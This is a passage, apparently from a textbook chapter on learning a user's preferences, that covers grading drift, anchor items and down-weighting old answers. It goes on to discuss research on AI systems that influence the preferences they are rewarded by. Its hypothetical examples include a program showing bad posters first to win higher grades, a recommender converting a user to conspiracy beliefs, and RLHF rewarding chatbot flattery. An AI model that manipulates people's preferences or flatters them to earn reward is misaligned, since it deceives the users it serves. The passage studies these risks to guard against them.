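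The program could fit a separate constant for each day, which recovers the correct slope here. But if Thursday's posters also had better lettering, and none of the model's features described lettering, the program couldn't separate the effect of the lettering from the effect of her stricter standards, because Thursday's constant would include both.

**Anchor items**, which are old posters that the program shows again among the new ones, solve this problem. If she gave three anchors 7, 8 and 9 on Monday and gives them 4, 5 and 6 on Thursday, the program subtracts 3 from all of Monday's grades. The pooled line then has the correct slope. Wang and Takagi (2005) proposed this for interactive evolution in *Improving the Performance of Predicting Users' Subjective Evaluation Characteristics*. Their program carries some candidates over to the next generation and uses the average change in those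 candidates' scores to put both generations on one scale.

They tested it only on simulated users, who graded on a five-point scale relative to the current generation. The search improved much faster with rescaled scores than with raw ones, especially in the early generations. The simulated users had fixed preferences, so the test covers only changes in the grading scale.

Each anchor uses up one of the designer's answers. If each grade is off by about a point, the shift estimated from two anchors is also off by about a point, so correcting for a smaller shift would do more harm than good. Eight anchors would halve the error but take up an entire round of questions. If the anchors change every round, the errors add up, and after five corrections with two anchors each, the total would typically be off by 2.2 points. Repeating the same two anchors keeps the error at about 1 point, but the designer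 is more likely to remember them.

The program should also choose the anchors at random rather than use the previous round's winners, even though an evolutionary search tends to keep those anyway. Because of the winner's curse, the winners' grades would tend to fall the second time even if her standards hadn't moved.

**Comparisons with earlier candidates** don't use the grading scale. If she compares the 70% poster with Monday's 40% poster on Thursday, she applies Thursday's standards to both, and the 3 points cancel out. Exoskeleton users gave this kind of answer when they compared each gait with the previous one. However, each comparison gives less information than a grade and uses a question that could have been about two new posters. And if her taste itself has changed, Monday's comparisons are as outdated as the grades.

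**Down-weighting old answers** is the only one of these remedies that deals with a change of taste. Each answer's squared error counts for less as it ages:

loss = Σᵢ γ^(age of answer *i*) × (*r*(*x*ᵢ) − *s*ᵢ)²

If γ is 0.9 and an answer's age is the number of answers given since, each new answer reduces the weight of every earlier one by 10%. Fifty answers then contain about as much information as 19 equally weighted ones. For a linear model with ten features, the average error variance rises from 0.2σ² to about 0.5σ². Discounting older answers is therefore worthwhile only if her taste has changed.

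Discounting old scores also works poorly when the person's scoring scale shifts. In the picture example, cutting the weight of Monday's grades to a tenth raises the fitted slope only to half its correct value, because Monday's posters are far from Thursday's and still strongly affect the fitted line. Wang and Takagi found that learning from recent scores alone beat learning from all of them, but the difference was smaller once they had rescaled the scores. So it makes sense to correct the scale first and discard old answers only if the anchors have changed order.

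Fatigue, by contrast, is a reason to give later grades less weight. If her grading error grows from 1 point to 1.5 during a long session, a late grade should get only 44% of the weight of an early one. A program that automatically gives the latest answers the most weight would be favoring the least accurate grades.

### When the program causes the change

The program chooses which posters the designer sees, so it can affect her standards as well as measure them. The experiment with the dog suggests that if we rewarded the program for the grades she gives, it could easily get higher grades by showing her bad posters first, so that mediocre ones look like progress.

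Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a formal model of such situations. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, actions change the state of the world and a fixed function gives the reward. Their version adds the person's current preferences, θ, to what an action can change:

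P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

The reward for an action now depends on the value of θ used to evaluate it. If different values of θ favour different behaviour, the mathematics doesn't determine which behaviour is best. Someone has to decide whether the person's earlier or later evaluation counts.

In one example, a program can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each further exposure at +100. The rewards Bob would report at each moment over three exposures add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Any program that maximizes this total and plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, although he strongly objected at first.

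The acquisition rules described earlier mostly plan only one question ahead, which rules out long campaigns of this kind. But short planning isn't complete protection. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust in the site later, so a program that optimizes only for the next click will choose it, while one that plans further ahead might not.

These toy examples with invented rewards prove that a program could have an incentive to change people's preferences, but not that this happens often. A program can also influence preferences without such an incentive. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak. So the designer's taste may shift a little each time she picks a winner in a close duel.

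### Which preference should count?

Suppose the designer preferred dense posters on Monday and prefers sparse ones on Thursday. She already has a poster she could use, and the search offers three more:

| Poster | Utility by Monday's taste | Utility by Thursday's taste |
|---|---|---|
| Existing favourite | 6 | 6 |
| Dense | 8 | 5 |
| Sparse | 5 | 8 |
| In between | 7 | 7 |

The dense poster wins if we judge by her *initial* preference. She formed that preference before the program could affect it, so under this standard the program gains nothing by changing what she says she likes. But the standard also makes the program ignore anything she has learned, which Carroll and colleagues call *lock-in*. They add that a program can serve someone's initial preference and still change the person for the worse. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition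 is to be a poet, and an assistant that holds him to this ambition makes him a poet who hates being one.

The sparse poster is the better choice by her *final* preference. By Thursday she has seen far more posters and knows better what to look for, as the practitioners did by the end of their grading. She also has to live with the result. But a program can do well by this standard through any influence that works, even lowering her expectations until she is content with anything. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF for chatbots resembles this case, because people judge an answer after reading it. That rewards a chatbot for winning the reader over, for instance with flattery.

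A *considered* preference is what she would want if she were well informed, had thought it over and nobody had manipulated her. This is how we defined true utility at the start, and it is the only one of the three standards that separates learning from manipulation. If she turned against dense posters because she saw one in the street and couldn't read it, the sparse poster should win. If she turned against them because the program showed her only sparse posters for three days, the answer is less clear. But nobody can observe a considered preference directly, and somebody has to decide what counts as thinking it over properly.

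Carroll and colleagues also propose a way to avoid the choice. The program may take an action only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every preference the person could come to have. Among those actions, it picks one that no other beats under all of those preferences. If these two tastes are the only possible ones, and doing nothing leaves the person with the existing favourite, the poster in between is the only new one that qualifies. The weakness is that no action qualifies when preferences conflict sharply, so in Bob's case the program would have to do nothing.

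Kanwal and Tran object that following a rule like this would often mean doing nothing in practice. They regard influence as unavoidable and want to limit it instead. They propose, but haven't tested, a method that models the person's beliefs as well as preferences and separates the program's choices from the design of the interface. The program could pursue the person's estimated well-being within several limits. For instance, it shouldn't make the person's factual beliefs less accurate, and the person should endorse the outcome afterwards.

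That endorsement comes from the final preference, so a program that had changed her taste could obtain it. A further limit is meant to prevent this. At each time *t*, the program compares the preferences it expects her to have with those she would have under some baseline, such as browsing the posters without help:

shift at time *t* = distance(average θₜ with the program, average θₜ under the baseline)

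Kanwal and Tran cap both the shift at any one time and the total. But the caps apply equally to good and bad changes, so a designer who learned a lot from excellent posters would reach the limit. The formula also compares averages, so a program that was equally likely to push her toward blue or red could have a shift of zero, even though it changed her taste every time.

The designer can approximate a considered preference without these methods. She can write down what she wants before the search starts. When it ends, she can wait a few days, then compare the finalists with her early favourites and a few posters picked at random from the original pile. If she now rejects a poster she loved on Monday, she should try to say why. "Nobody could read it from across the street" is a reason she would have accepted on Monday too, so she has probably learned something. If she can say only that it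 looks wrong next to the others, she should look at it again on its own.
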